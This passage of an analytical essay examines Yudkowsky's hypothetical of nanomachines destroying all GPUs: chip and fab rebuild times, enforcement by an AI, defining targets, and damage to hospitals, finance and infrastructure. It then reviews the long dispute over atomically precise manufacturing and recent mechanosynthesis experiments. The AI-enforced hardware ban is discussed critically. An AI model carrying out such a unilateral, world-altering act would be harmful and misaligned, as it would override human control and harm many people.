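Critics of the GPU example have called it a stalling tactic, because factories would make more chips. If someone destroyed only the chips, the delay could be short. The estimates for the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026 imply that the industry sold about 11 million H100-equivalents in six months, or some 60,000 a day. At that rate, it could replace the entire mid-2026 stock in about 17 months. It could supply enough chips for the 29,000-chip training run in half a day, though installing them would take longer.

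This calculation assumes that people would still want to buy GPUs. Investors might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware that could melt again. Frightened governments might restrict sales, or they might just as easily decide that they needed to rebuild before their rivals did. In either case, AI safety researchers would lose their computers too, and would have to work without them during the delay.

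If the factories were destroyed as well, recovery would take much longer. Nearly all leading AI chips are made by TSMC, which has most of its plants in Taiwan. As Epoch AI explains, the chips also need fast memory, which comes mostly from three companies, and the factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the finest patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and one can weigh about 150 tonnes.

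TSMC's Arizona plants give some idea of how long rebuilding would take and what it would cost. The company announced its first advanced plant there in May 2020 and began volume production about four and a half years later, in late 2024. In 2024 it put its investment in three Arizona plants at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. A government that treated rebuilding as an emergency could skip some of the delays over permits and labour. But TSMC could order working machines from ASML and bring in engineers who had run similar plants in Taiwan, whereas after a worldwide loss every country would want the same machines and people at once.

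Losing all chips and all advanced plants once might therefore stop new production for roughly four or five years, and output might take several more to recover. If the toolmakers' factories were also destroyed, the delay could plausibly exceed a decade, but there is no good precedent for estimating it. Yudkowsky expected people to rebuild within a generation after a nuclear attack on chip factories. The skilled workers and design files would still exist, and any manufacturer outside the main supply chain would have a head start. Huawei, for example, already has its chips made without TSMC, and in 2025 they made up about 6 percent of the AI chips in Epoch's count.

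### Preventing people from building more

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky specified nanomachines that would melt all the "GPU farms" and then prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He said this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock".

This is more demanding than burning all GPUs because the machines would have to keep working for years, everywhere, against people who wanted them gone. It is less demanding because they could leave individual GPUs alone, so a gamer or a small clinic might keep theirs. The limit would also be severe, since a single chip like the one in the example would need 7,900 years for a run of 10^26 operations.

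The limit would weaken if chips kept improving. Epoch AI reports that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. After about 19 years at that rate, one chip could do the 10^26-operation run in a year. If better algorithms also halved the requirement every year, it would take about 8 years. Both figures are probably too low if nobody could buy GPUs in bulk, because much of the money for better chips would disappear. Even so, whoever controlled the machines would probably have to tighten the rule eventually.

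One critic in a later discussion saw a contradiction in permanent enforcement by an AI. An AI enforcing the ban would need its own computers. Either it could run without GPUs, in which case GPUs are not essential to powerful AI, or some GPUs would have to survive. The critic added that without enforcement, people would build more GPUs, and those responsible for the first attack would probably be in prison or dead by then.

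The contradiction is avoidable if the AI's owner exempts its own hardware, or if the machines follow a fixed rule without AI supervision. An exemption would leave one group with the world's only large supply of AI computing, which would strengthen Christiano's political objection. A fixed rule would avoid that, but people would have time to study it and look for gaps.

### Deciding what counts as a GPU

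People would have a strong reason to build hardware that did the work of a GPU but that the machines would not identify as one. A participant in the 2021 discussion predicted that chip designers would find out which features the machines detected and design an AI chip without them. To prevent this, the machines might have to destroy many more kinds of chip. Another participant agreed that further steps might be necessary, but thought that anyone able to melt all the GPUs could also take those steps.

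Export controls have already produced a milder version of this contest, in which American officials could at least rewrite the rules as each new chip appeared. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, with limits based partly on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The government tightened the rules in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened its rules later that year.

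Any simple numerical limit has similar problems. One commenter asked whether the plan was to destroy every computer capable of more than 10^15 operations per second. An H100 exceeds this limit with 8-bit numbers, at nearly 2 × 10^15, but falls just below it with 16-bit numbers, which it processes about half as fast. A company could also connect thousands of chips that are each below the limit.

A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, as well as on its peak speed. Li found that the world's peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, a measure that takes account of all three, grew 4.6-fold. A definition based on peak speed alone would leave out much of that improvement.

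A limit that counts GPUs instead of operations would still be hard to define. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU already joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and the company Cerebras makes a single processor from nearly an entire silicon wafer. If the limit were one networked GPU, designers would try to make that GPU as large as possible. "Networked" is also hard to define, because almost every computer is on the internet and volunteers have long pooled their home computers for scientific projects.

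Ordinary processors are the hardest case, because banning them would mean banning computing. Critics have pointed out that they can now run AI models that were state of the art less than a decade ago. A defender of the GPU example replied that GPUs are about 20 times better for this work. An older estimate found that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard halved every 16 months. Even if that rate continued, ordinary processors would need about six years to make up the difference. The defender expected it to take decades, because the old rate depended on researchers having GPUs for their experiments. If so, a ban could exempt ordinary processors for a long time, but not indefinitely.

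### Damage to hospitals, finance and communications

Yudkowsky's scenario requires machines that destroy GPUs without harming people or vital infrastructure. The harm from losing the chips themselves would depend largely on which chips were destroyed. If the machines destroyed only large groups of AI chips, most hospital record systems, card payments and phone services would probably keep working, since they depend mainly on other hardware. The roughly one billion people who use OpenAI's products would lose them, along with many of the AI features in search engines, office software and social media.

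Losing individual GPUs as well would disrupt more of daily life. Hospitals use them to turn scanner data into images and to plan radiotherapy, so some patients would wait longer for a diagnosis or treatment. Banks use them to detect fraud and calculate risks, and communications companies use them to filter spam and process video. Many of these organisations could switch to slower processors or older methods, but they would all have to do it at the same time and without warning.

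The financial damage could spread even if every bank's own computers survived. AI chips often cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so 20 million of them would cost several hundred billion dollars, not counting servers and buildings. Epoch AI notes that some companies have borrowed against their data centres. Their lenders would lose much of the collateral for those loans. The largest owners of the chips are also among the most valuable companies on the stock market.

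Physical damage would be hard to confine to the chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, and some of them house AI chips alongside servers that run websites, business software and public services. Heat or fire from melting hardware could damage those servers and endanger the people working there.

Attacking the factories to prevent rebuilding would cause shortages well outside AI. TSMC also makes chips for smartphones, and the companies that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for phones, cars and games consoles. In 2025, AI companies' demand alone raised prices for those industries. The United States would lose the most AI hardware, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply. If the machines also had to destroy ordinary processors to close gaps in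 their definition of a target, hospitals, banks and phone networks everywhere would lose the computers they need to operate.

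## The dispute over whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible

Yudkowsky's version of the GPU scenario fails if nobody can ever build working machinery with atomic precision. Scientists have argued for more than thirty years over whether this is possible and have not settled it. Richard Jones, a British physicist and one of Drexler's most persistent critics, accepts that Drexler's designs break no law of physics but thinks they are the least promising way to build molecular machines. Drexler's case rests on detailed calculations about parts that nobody has yet been able to make and test.

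The two sides often argue about different claims. Ben Snodin, who researched the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes three versions of atomically precise manufacturing (APM). In core APM, nanoscale machines with an exact atomic structure mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products that also have an exact atomic structure. Complex APM adds very stiff parts, a vacuum, many operations per second and a series of ever larger machines that join small products into big ones. Consequential APM is complex APM that can make a wide range of high-performance goods at a cost of $1,000 per kilogram or less, using machinery that produces its own weight in goods at least every three days.

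Core APM is possible, since living cells already contain it. Drexler's nanofactory would easily qualify as consequential APM, because he expects it to produce its own weight at least 25 times faster than Snodin's threshold. Proof that core APM is possible can leave open whether such a nanofactory could be built, and an objection to the nanofactory may not apply to core APM.

### The calculations in *Nanosystems*

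Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* makes the main technical case for the more ambitious claims. It uses ordinary physics to work out how well machine parts a few nanometres across would perform if someone could make them.

Heat is an obvious difficulty. At room temperature every part of a machine vibrates, and a tool tip that vibrates too widely will put a molecule in the wrong place. How far the tip strays depends on how stiffly the machine holds it. Heat gives each direction of movement an average energy of kT/2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Pushing a spring a distance x from its resting point takes an energy of ½ × stiffness × x². Setting the average of this equal to kT/2 gives

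mean square displacement = kT ÷ stiffness.

Suppose a machine at 300 kelvin (27 °C) holds its tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. Then

(1.38 × 10^-23 × 300) ÷ 10 = 4.1 × 10^-22 square metres.

The square root, about 2 × 10^-11 metres or 0.02 nanometres, is the typical displacement in any one direction. This is well within the 0.1 nanometres that Drexler requires. Quantum uncertainty also blurs a part's position, but the reference work AccessScience describes thermal vibration as overwhelmingly more important at room temperature.

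A spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would stretch 10 centimetres under the weight of an apple, but that stiffness is harder to achieve in a small part than in a large one. A part shrunk to a tenth of its size, with the same shape and material, has a tenth of the stiffness. At 0.1 newtons per metre the tip would typically stray by 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Drexler prefers diamondoid because diamond is hundreds of times more rigid than typical protein. Even diamondoid parts become much less accurate when they are very thin. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives thermal displacements of about 0.01 nanometres for a diamondoid rod 10 nanometres long and 1 nanometre wide, and about 0.10 nanometres for one 0.3 nanometres wide.

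Extra stiffness reduces mistakes dramatically. In a simple model where the tip can stray in two sideways directions, the chance of finding it more than a distance d from its target is

exp(−stiffness × d² ÷ 2kT).

For a distance of 0.1 nanometres and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this probability is about 1 in 175,000. Doubling the stiffness squares the probability, to about 1 in 30 billion. At 29 newtons per metre it is about 1 in 10^15. Drexler calculated the same error rate for a proposed manipulator arm, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a machine that misplaced one atom in 10^15 would make about 50 billion mistakes per kilogram. The designs would therefore need spare parts and ways of tolerating faults.

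The argument that such machines could work quickly is simpler. An arm 100 nanometres long moving at 10 centimetres per second, a slow speed for a human hand, would travel its own length in a millionth of a second. If it placed one atom each time it did so, it would place 10^10 atoms in 10^4 seconds, or just under three hours. Building a one-kilogram object in that time would take about 5 × 10^15 arms working in parallel. If each arm and its share of the supporting machinery contained 10^10 atoms, the whole factory would also weigh about a kilogram, so it could fit on a desk and copy itself in the same three hours.

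Open Philanthropy lists the book's main targets, including these:

| Capability | Target in *Nanosystems* | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning reactive molecules | about 0.1 nanometres | carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart |
| Operations by each device | more than 10^6 per second | a bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids per second |
| Assembling a 1 kg object | under 10^4 seconds | 10^4 seconds is about 2.8 hours |
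| Doubling the production machinery | under 10^4 seconds | some bacteria double in about 10 minutes |
| Tensile strength of large parts | more than 5 × 10^10 pascals | strong steel wire breaks at about 2 × 10^9 pascals |

The book also outlines a nanofactory that might meet them. In Freitas and Merkle's description, a mechanism at the entrance would sort and orient small organic molecules. The system would have ten stages, each with larger machines than the last, and would make a product about 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour.

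None of this explains how to make the first arm. An engineer can sometimes calculate what a device would do long before anyone has the tools to build it, just as people worked out the basic physics of space rockets decades before one flew. Drexler calls this method "theoretical applied science" and defends it in an appendix. It works only if the calculations include everything important, and most of Drexler's critics think his calculations don't.

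### Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers"

The most famous attack came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He strongly supported other kinds of nanotechnology. According to the summary line of his 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", Drexler's nanometre-scale robots would "never" arrive.

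Smalley pictured a robot that builds things by moving single atoms. An atom in a chemical reaction interacts with the atoms around it, so the robot would need many fingers to control them all. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

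*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men argued about whether such assemblers are possible. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that handle individual atoms. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He argued that fingers are unnecessary because enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them.

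Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water and that nobody can use them to make steel, copper, titanium or a crystal of silicon. He argued that machines that needed water could build little beyond the materials of living things, while machines that worked without it would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He also asked how a machine would detect that one of its enzymes was damaged and needed replacing.

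Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as water and random motion do in a cell, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Ordinary engineering methods, such as backup parts, would deal with breakdowns. He expected well-chosen reactions to run at about a million steps per second, as reliably as a digital computer.

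In the last letter, Smalley argued that just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love, pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction other than the desired one. He thought the reactions that would work reliably this way formed "a very, very short list". He also accused Drexler of frightening children. Before visiting schools near Houston he had read thirty student essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible.

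Jones, though a sceptic himself, thinks a central part of Smalley's argument is wrong. He explains in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary chemistry. Chemists picture a reaction as a path across a landscape in which height represents energy. The starting materials sit in one deep valley and the product in another, with a mountain pass between them. The atoms could in principle move in an enormous number of directions, but in a flask they nearly always take the easy route over the pass, with no fingers to guide them. Holding one of the molecules still removes some of the wrong directions and should make the reaction easier.

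He also cites an experiment in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used an STM to push together fragments of two iodobenzene molecules and join them into one molecule of biphenyl. They worked at 20 kelvin, or −253 °C, and had to add and remove electrons with the probe, so the experiment is far from demonstrating a million reactions per second at room temperature. But Jones suspects that Smalley's argument would rule out exactly this sort of reaction. One of his readers added that Smalley was mistaken about water, because some enzymes work without it.

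Smalley's argument about fingers would count against even core APM if it were correct, but it fails. His remark that the list of dependable reactions is short has held up better. Complex APM needs enough of these reactions to build stiff machinery, and we cannot tell from theory alone whether enough exist. Experiments up to 2026 have made the list longer, but it is still short.

### Brownian motion and sticky surfaces

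Jones's own criticism is about mechanics. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he considers the miniature submarines that magazines liked to draw in a patient's blood. Unlike a full-size submarine, a nanoscale one would halt almost as soon as its engine stopped, because at that size the fluid's viscosity matters far more than momentum. Water molecules would constantly knock it about, an effect called Brownian motion. Its parts would flex, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

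Jones argues that the shaking and the sticking would hamper machines with tightly fitting parts, while living cells make use of both. Molecules in a cell drift until they bump into another molecule of the right shape and stick to it. Jones therefore expects more from soft machines that imitate biology than from tiny gears and bearings. He adds that no large industry supports the rigid approach, whereas chipmakers have decades of experience making small things from silicon.

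Drexler complained in a letter to the magazine that he had not designed the submarine, and that Jones had criticised an artist's fantasy and ignored *Nanosystems*. Three chapters of the book deal with these forces. He wrote that ignoring them in molecular engineering would be like ignoring gravity or air in aeronautics. He also said that well-designed molecular bearings could have far less friction than ordinary ones.

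The friction is low because the atoms on the shaft and its sleeve have different spacings, so some atoms are always climbing over a bump while others are sliding down one. The pushes and pulls nearly cancel, and the shaft turns easily even though the surfaces attract each other strongly. Physicists have measured very low friction of this kind between layers of graphite, but nobody has built the diamondoid bearings in the book.

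In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Jones conceded that no one who had read *Nanosystems* could think Drexler was unaware of the problems. They still disagreed about strategy. Drexler wanted to engineer around thermal motion and surface forces, while Jones wanted to exploit them as cells do. Jones wrote that "experiment will decide", and suspected that the result would surprise them both.

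A vacuum inside Drexler's sealed nanofactory would avoid some of these problems, because there would be no liquid to slow the parts down or knock them about, though they would still vibrate from their own heat. The machines in the GPU scenario would have to leave the factory and work among air, water and dust, where everything Jones says about the submarine would apply to them. Complex APM could therefore be possible even if the machines Yudkowsky describes are not.

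Another worry is that very small pieces of diamond might not keep their shape. The outer carbon layers of a tiny, bare diamond crystal can rearrange into something like graphite. Covering the surface with hydrogen can prevent this. Adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of diamond covered in hydrogen, is so stable that chemists can melt it at 270 °C and let it crystallise again. But a machine that built diamond would have to strip the hydrogen from part of the surface before adding more carbon, leaving that part exposed while the machine worked.

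Jones gave advocates of rigid diamondoid machines a list of technical challenges. In a later interview, included in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he said he saw little progress on them. Slow progress is weak evidence that the machines are impossible, because few people have worked on the problem. But it means that Drexler's calculations have undergone few tests that might have exposed a mistake.

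### From soft machines to hard ones

Drexler and Jones agree that designed proteins and DNA are the best place to start, but Jones doubts that engineers could ever use them to make the rigid machinery described in *Nanosystems*.

Jones has good reason for doubt, because proteins depend on the motion that rigid machines must suppress. He thinks protein machines work because they are floppy. He likens binding to a hand fitting a glove, rather than the lock and key often used in textbooks, because the protein and the molecule it binds both change shape to fit. In some cases binding also makes the protein softer, letting it vibrate more freely, which helps hold the pair together. Cooling a protein far enough stops its slow, large-scale vibrations, and the protein stops working at about the same temperature.

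A floppy machine in water is poorly suited to building a stiff one that has to stay dry, because it is less accurate and because many of the reactive molecules suitable for building diamond would react with the water first. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposes solving this in stages. Molecules would first assemble themselves into medium-sized blocks, which don't need to be positioned as precisely as single atoms. Simple machines made from these blocks would work in liquid and build better machines, and engineers would introduce dry compartments and diamondoid only near the end.

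Errors could stop the process early. The US National Research Council's review *A Matter of Size* (2006) points out that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a serious one rises with the number of parts. If one join in 10,000 goes wrong, a structure with 10,000 joins would come out perfect about 37 percent of the time, but one with 100,000 joins would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Manufacturers and living cells avoid this problem by removing bad components before they use them. A soft path to APM would need to do the same at every stage.

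Drexler's plan doesn't require a protein to build diamond directly, but it replaces one very difficult step with several that are still difficult. Nobody has shown that the machines at each stage could build those of the next. If Jones is right about this, complex APM might be physically possible but still out of reach, or engineers might have to take the hard path, using scanning probes.

### Moriarty and the range of materials

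Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who works with scanning probes, is more sympathetic to the hard path, and he agrees with Jones that Smalley misunderstood mechanosynthesis. But in an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he says he has never been able to see why people think the schemes proposed for diamond would extend to all other materials.

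Diamond suits mechanosynthesis unusually well because each carbon atom forms strong bonds in fixed directions, so an atom in the right place tends to stay there. In a metal part built atom by atom, the atoms might move before the machine finished. The National Research Council notes that researchers had found it fairly easy to arrange metal atoms on smooth metal surfaces, but that the bonds were weak and the patterns survived only at extremely low temperatures.

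Drexler can fairly reply that APM does not require every material. Even in *Engines of Creation* he wrote that assemblers would "not be able to build everything that could exist". But he has sometimes promised a wide range of products. In his 2003 reply to Smalley, he listed metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes among the things chemists can already make, and said that positional control would allow large products with "chemically diverse structures". Open Philanthropy could not tell how much he and Moriarty really disagreed.

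Their difference matters most for consequential APM, which by definition makes a wide range of products. If only diamond and a few similar materials worked, a factory might produce excellent cutting tools and very strong cables but no complete computer or medical device. That limit would not necessarily rule out the GPU scenario, since a machine built to do one job needs fewer materials than a factory that can make almost anything. The machine would still need to obtain energy, move, and recognise its targets, and nobody knows whether diamondoid alone would be enough for all three.

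### What living cells can and cannot show

Advocates often answer sceptics by pointing to the ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine. It adds amino acids one at a time to make molecules with an exact structure, including the proteins that go into new ribosomes. A bacterial ribosome has about 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA, and under the right conditions these parts assemble themselves in a test tube.

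Ribosomes therefore show that core APM is possible. They also refute some general objections, such as the claim that heat or quantum uncertainty must prevent molecular machines from working. Cells show that molecular machinery can be fast and cheap overall. Some bacteria double every ten minutes, well within Snodin's three-day threshold, and wood costs far less than $1,000 per kilogram.

But the ribosome is very different from the machines in *Nanosystems*. It is soft, works in water and relies on random motion to bring its supplies. It adds about 20 amino acids per second, while Drexler's target for a single device is about 50,000 times faster. It gets roughly one amino acid wrong in every few thousand, whereas Drexler's arm is supposed to make one mistake in 10^15 operations. It makes only chains, built from a standard set of 20 amino acids, and the chains then fold up by themselves. No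 living thing has a stiff, general-purpose factory that works in a vacuum, so biology offers no example of complex APM.

Drexler gets from one to the other by arguing that engineers should be able to do better than evolution. As Jones summarises the argument, evolution was limited to poor materials and could improve its designs only by accident, while engineers can choose diamond and plan ahead. Jones counters that billions of years of evolution have adapted life very closely to the physics of the nanoscale, so what looks like a poor material may be a good one for the job. *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009) reprints a comment in which he describes his book *Soft Machines* as essentially a refutation of Drexler's argument from biology.

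Drexler's favourite comparison is that his machines would be as far from biology as a jet aircraft is from a bird. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that technology can never surpass nature, but it gives no reason to think that this particular technology will. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and people eventually built aircraft that fly much faster than any bird. But nobody in 1850 could have learned from watching birds that jets would work. People learned that only after developing engines and new materials and making many flights that ended in crashes.

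### What outside reviewers concluded

Several institutions outside the dispute have tried to judge it. *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (Nelson and Shipbaugh, 1995) was an early review for RAND, an American research organisation. It concluded that scientists would need to do much more basic and applied research before anyone could realistically assess the long-term prospects, and suggested a careful study of feasibility.

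Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were more dismissive in 2004. Their joint report on nanotechnology found nothing in peer-reviewed research to suggest that such machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies were interested in developing them. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the report dealt with the subject. Those pages cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. They seemed to be about small, mobile assemblers, not factories.

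In *Engines of Distortion*, Drexler (2005) objected that the report had twice misstated his views while citing publications in which he said the opposite. His objection was reasonable, since he had moved from assemblers to factories by 1992. Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology* describes how opponents still kept attacking the assemblers in his 1986 book. The Royal Society's finding is better evidence of how little interest mainstream scientists had in molecular manufacturing than of whether it could work.

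The American review was more thorough, though only about four pages of it covered large-scale APM. Congress had asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing, and the National Research Council's committee chose to consider more ambitious systems as well. It said that to make large objects, such systems would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. The committee acknowledged that Drexler had given technical arguments, based on accepted scientific knowledge, that all three were achievable.

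The committee did not identify a specific flaw in his calculations, but it did not endorse them, because too many of the central ideas had never been demonstrated in an experiment. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It added that calculating whether a structure would be stable does not show how to build it.

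The committee compared APM with two other cases of visionary engineering, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on reaching space with rockets and the modern idea of a space elevator, a cable that vehicles would climb into orbit. Rockets have since taken people to the Moon, but nobody has built a space elevator. Sound calculations were available in both cases, so they were not enough to tell which would succeed. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theoretical models. Drexler has since called its recommendations favourable, which is true of the advice on research but overstates the committee's confidence in APM.

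Open Philanthropy's 2015 review found no scientific consensus on whether APM is possible, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. It mainly summarized expert opinion, based on conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone. They generally thought some form of APM was plausible in principle, but Open Philanthropy could not establish which features each of them considered realistic. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the review, disclosed that he had once worked with Drexler at Oxford, and said the review relied heavily on Drexler's perspective because so few others had worked on the subject.

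Supporters sometimes treat the lack of a published refutation as a point in Drexler's favour. A sceptic who discussed this with Snodin thought it meant very little. The sceptic's reasoning was that scientists who decide the designs would not work have no reason to spend months proving it, because the result would not help their research or careers, and arguing with Drexler had not helped Smalley's reputation. Snodin agreed about the incentives but still counted the absence of a good rebuttal as some evidence that APM is possible.

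## What laboratories have built with atomic precision so far

Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, can now press a molecule against a chosen spot on a silicon surface to leave two carbon atoms there, then use another molecule to add two more. The largest pattern they have reported building this way contains 18 carbon atoms. Their work is the closest anyone on the hard path has come to the mechanosynthesis Drexler proposed. On the soft path, laboratories make much bigger structures from DNA and protein, as many as a trillion copies at a time, but with far less control over the position of each atom.

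### From xenon atoms to chemical bonds

In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported that they had positioned single xenon atoms on cold nickel by dragging them with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). Xenon barely reacts with anything, so the atoms stuck only weakly to the metal. Open Philanthropy uses the best-known result, the letters "IBM" spelled out in individual atoms, to illustrate the hard path.

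Strong chemical bonds are harder to control. During the 1990s, researchers learned to use the microscope's current to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off hydrogen-coated silicon, then let in a gas whose molecules stuck only to the bare spots. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method has produced transistors that depend on a single atom. It also notes that the gas molecules land at random angles, and that truly precise placement has worked with only a few substances, including phosphorus and arsenic.

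In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan moved single atoms using only mechanical force. They used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between its tip and a surface and doesn't need an electric current. They pulled one chosen atom out of a silicon surface by pressing the tip gently against the silicon, and they could also put an atom back into a gap.

Probes have made new carbon molecules too. In 2019, a team used one to strip the side groups from a flat molecule, leaving a ring of 18 carbon atoms. But chemists had already joined all 18 when they made the starting molecule. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, explain that most probe chemistry works on molecules lying on a surface and makes products that spread out along it. Many useful devices would also need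 parts that rise above the surface.

The tip was one of the obstacles. An ordinary STM has a sharp metal needle, and the people using it often don't know which atom is at the end or how it is bonded to the rest. Touching the surface can also change the end. This matters little for dragging xenon atoms around, but the outcome of a chemical reaction depends on the exact structure of both the tip and what it reacts with.

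### How the inverted microscope works

CBN Nano instead made the probe the workpiece and used molecules on the surface beneath it as needles. The probe is a small silicon pyramid, which the researchers heat until the top becomes a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, with the atoms in regular rows. They scatter tall, narrow molecules on a second piece of silicon underneath. As the probe passes over one of these molecules, a tiny current flows between them, and variations in the current form an image of the terrace.

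Each molecule has a rigid cage of adamantane, the ten-carbon fragment of diamond, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs attach the cage to the lower surface. Two carbon atoms sit at the top, capped by an iodine atom that stops them from reacting too early. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but they give poor images, so the researchers avoid them.

To carry out a reaction, the researchers first pick a molecule and a target on the probe. They raise the voltage to knock off the iodine, usually some distance from the target so that the iodine doesn't contaminate it. This exposes a highly reactive carbon end. They line it up with the target, set the voltage to zero, move the surfaces a fixed distance closer, draw them apart and take another image. If nothing has happened, they try again 50 picometres deeper, about a third of the distance between neighbouring carbon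 atoms in diamond.

A molecule that has gained or lost atoms produces a different kind of image, so the researchers can check both sides of the reaction. They can then move to a fresh molecule and inspect the same spot. One molecule can reach an area up to 100 nanometres across, and the researchers can use many molecules in turn at a single site. In effect, they have a supply of identical tips whose structure chemists chose in advance.

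Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who spent decades working out the theory of diamond mechanosynthesis, are among the dozens of co-authors. The company described an early molecular tool in August 2025. According to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the company's scientists, the tool carried a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, nearly the smallest possible piece for building with carbon.

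### Removing hydrogen and adding carbon

In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues reported removing single, chosen hydrogen atoms from the probe. They calculated that a hydrogen atom would have about 2 electronvolts less energy on the molecule than on the silicon, so the transfer is favourable. At a distance, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts impedes the transfer, but bringing the surfaces together lowers the barrier until it vanishes.

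The experiment was run at 4.4 kelvin, or about −269 °C, where 1.2 electronvolts is about 3,000 times the typical thermal energy, so heat is very unlikely to have moved the atom across. The voltage was zero, so no current could have moved it either. The mechanical push is the only likely cause. It worked in 27 of 28 trials, a sample small enough that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent.

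Adding atoms is more important for manufacturing, and Cowie and colleagues reported doing it in May 2026. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from a silicon probe, which left reactive sites on either side of a shallow trough. Then they pressed a molecular tool against one site so that the carbon atom at its end bonded to the silicon. When they pulled back, the bond between the tool's germanium atom and its pair of carbon atoms broke, leaving the pair on the probe. According to simulations, the pair then tipped over to bridge the trough.

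The researchers repeated this nine times to make an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms. They also pressed fresh tools against carbon pairs that were already in place, which turned them into four-carbon chains. One sequence produced two such chains side by side, using four transfers:

| Transfer | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
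| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Each rate counts only attempts that started from a correct structure. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the eight-carbon sequence without a mistake. The most common identifiable failure, seen in 9 of 351 attempts, was the tool picking up a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon. The last transfer may succeed less often because the neighbouring chain gets in the way. One proposed explanation is that the tool accidentally bonds to the finished chain.

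As the surfaces separate, either the tool's germanium–carbon bond or the new carbon–silicon bond could break. Calculations on small stand-in molecules gave their strengths as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, respectively. The tool's bond was slightly stronger, so the carbon should often have gone back with the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The US National Research Council had asked for experiments tied to theoretical models, and this mismatch is a small example of why calculations in this field need them.

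The researchers also had to identify the products partly by interpretation, because the images do not show chemical bonds directly. They compared the images with simulated ones and ruled out alternatives. A companion paper from the company, *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), provides a cross-check for the carbon pairs. It describes making the same structure by a different route, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules on silicon. The four-carbon chain has no such check because nobody had reported it before.

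### Removing silicon and correcting a mistake

The tool was much less dependable without a prepared surface. In June 2026, Blue, Morin and colleagues used it on silicon with no hydrogen coating, which has reactive sites everywhere (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*). It left its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. The carbon could also settle in more than one position, which limited the researchers to about five operations in a row when they wanted a particular arrangement.

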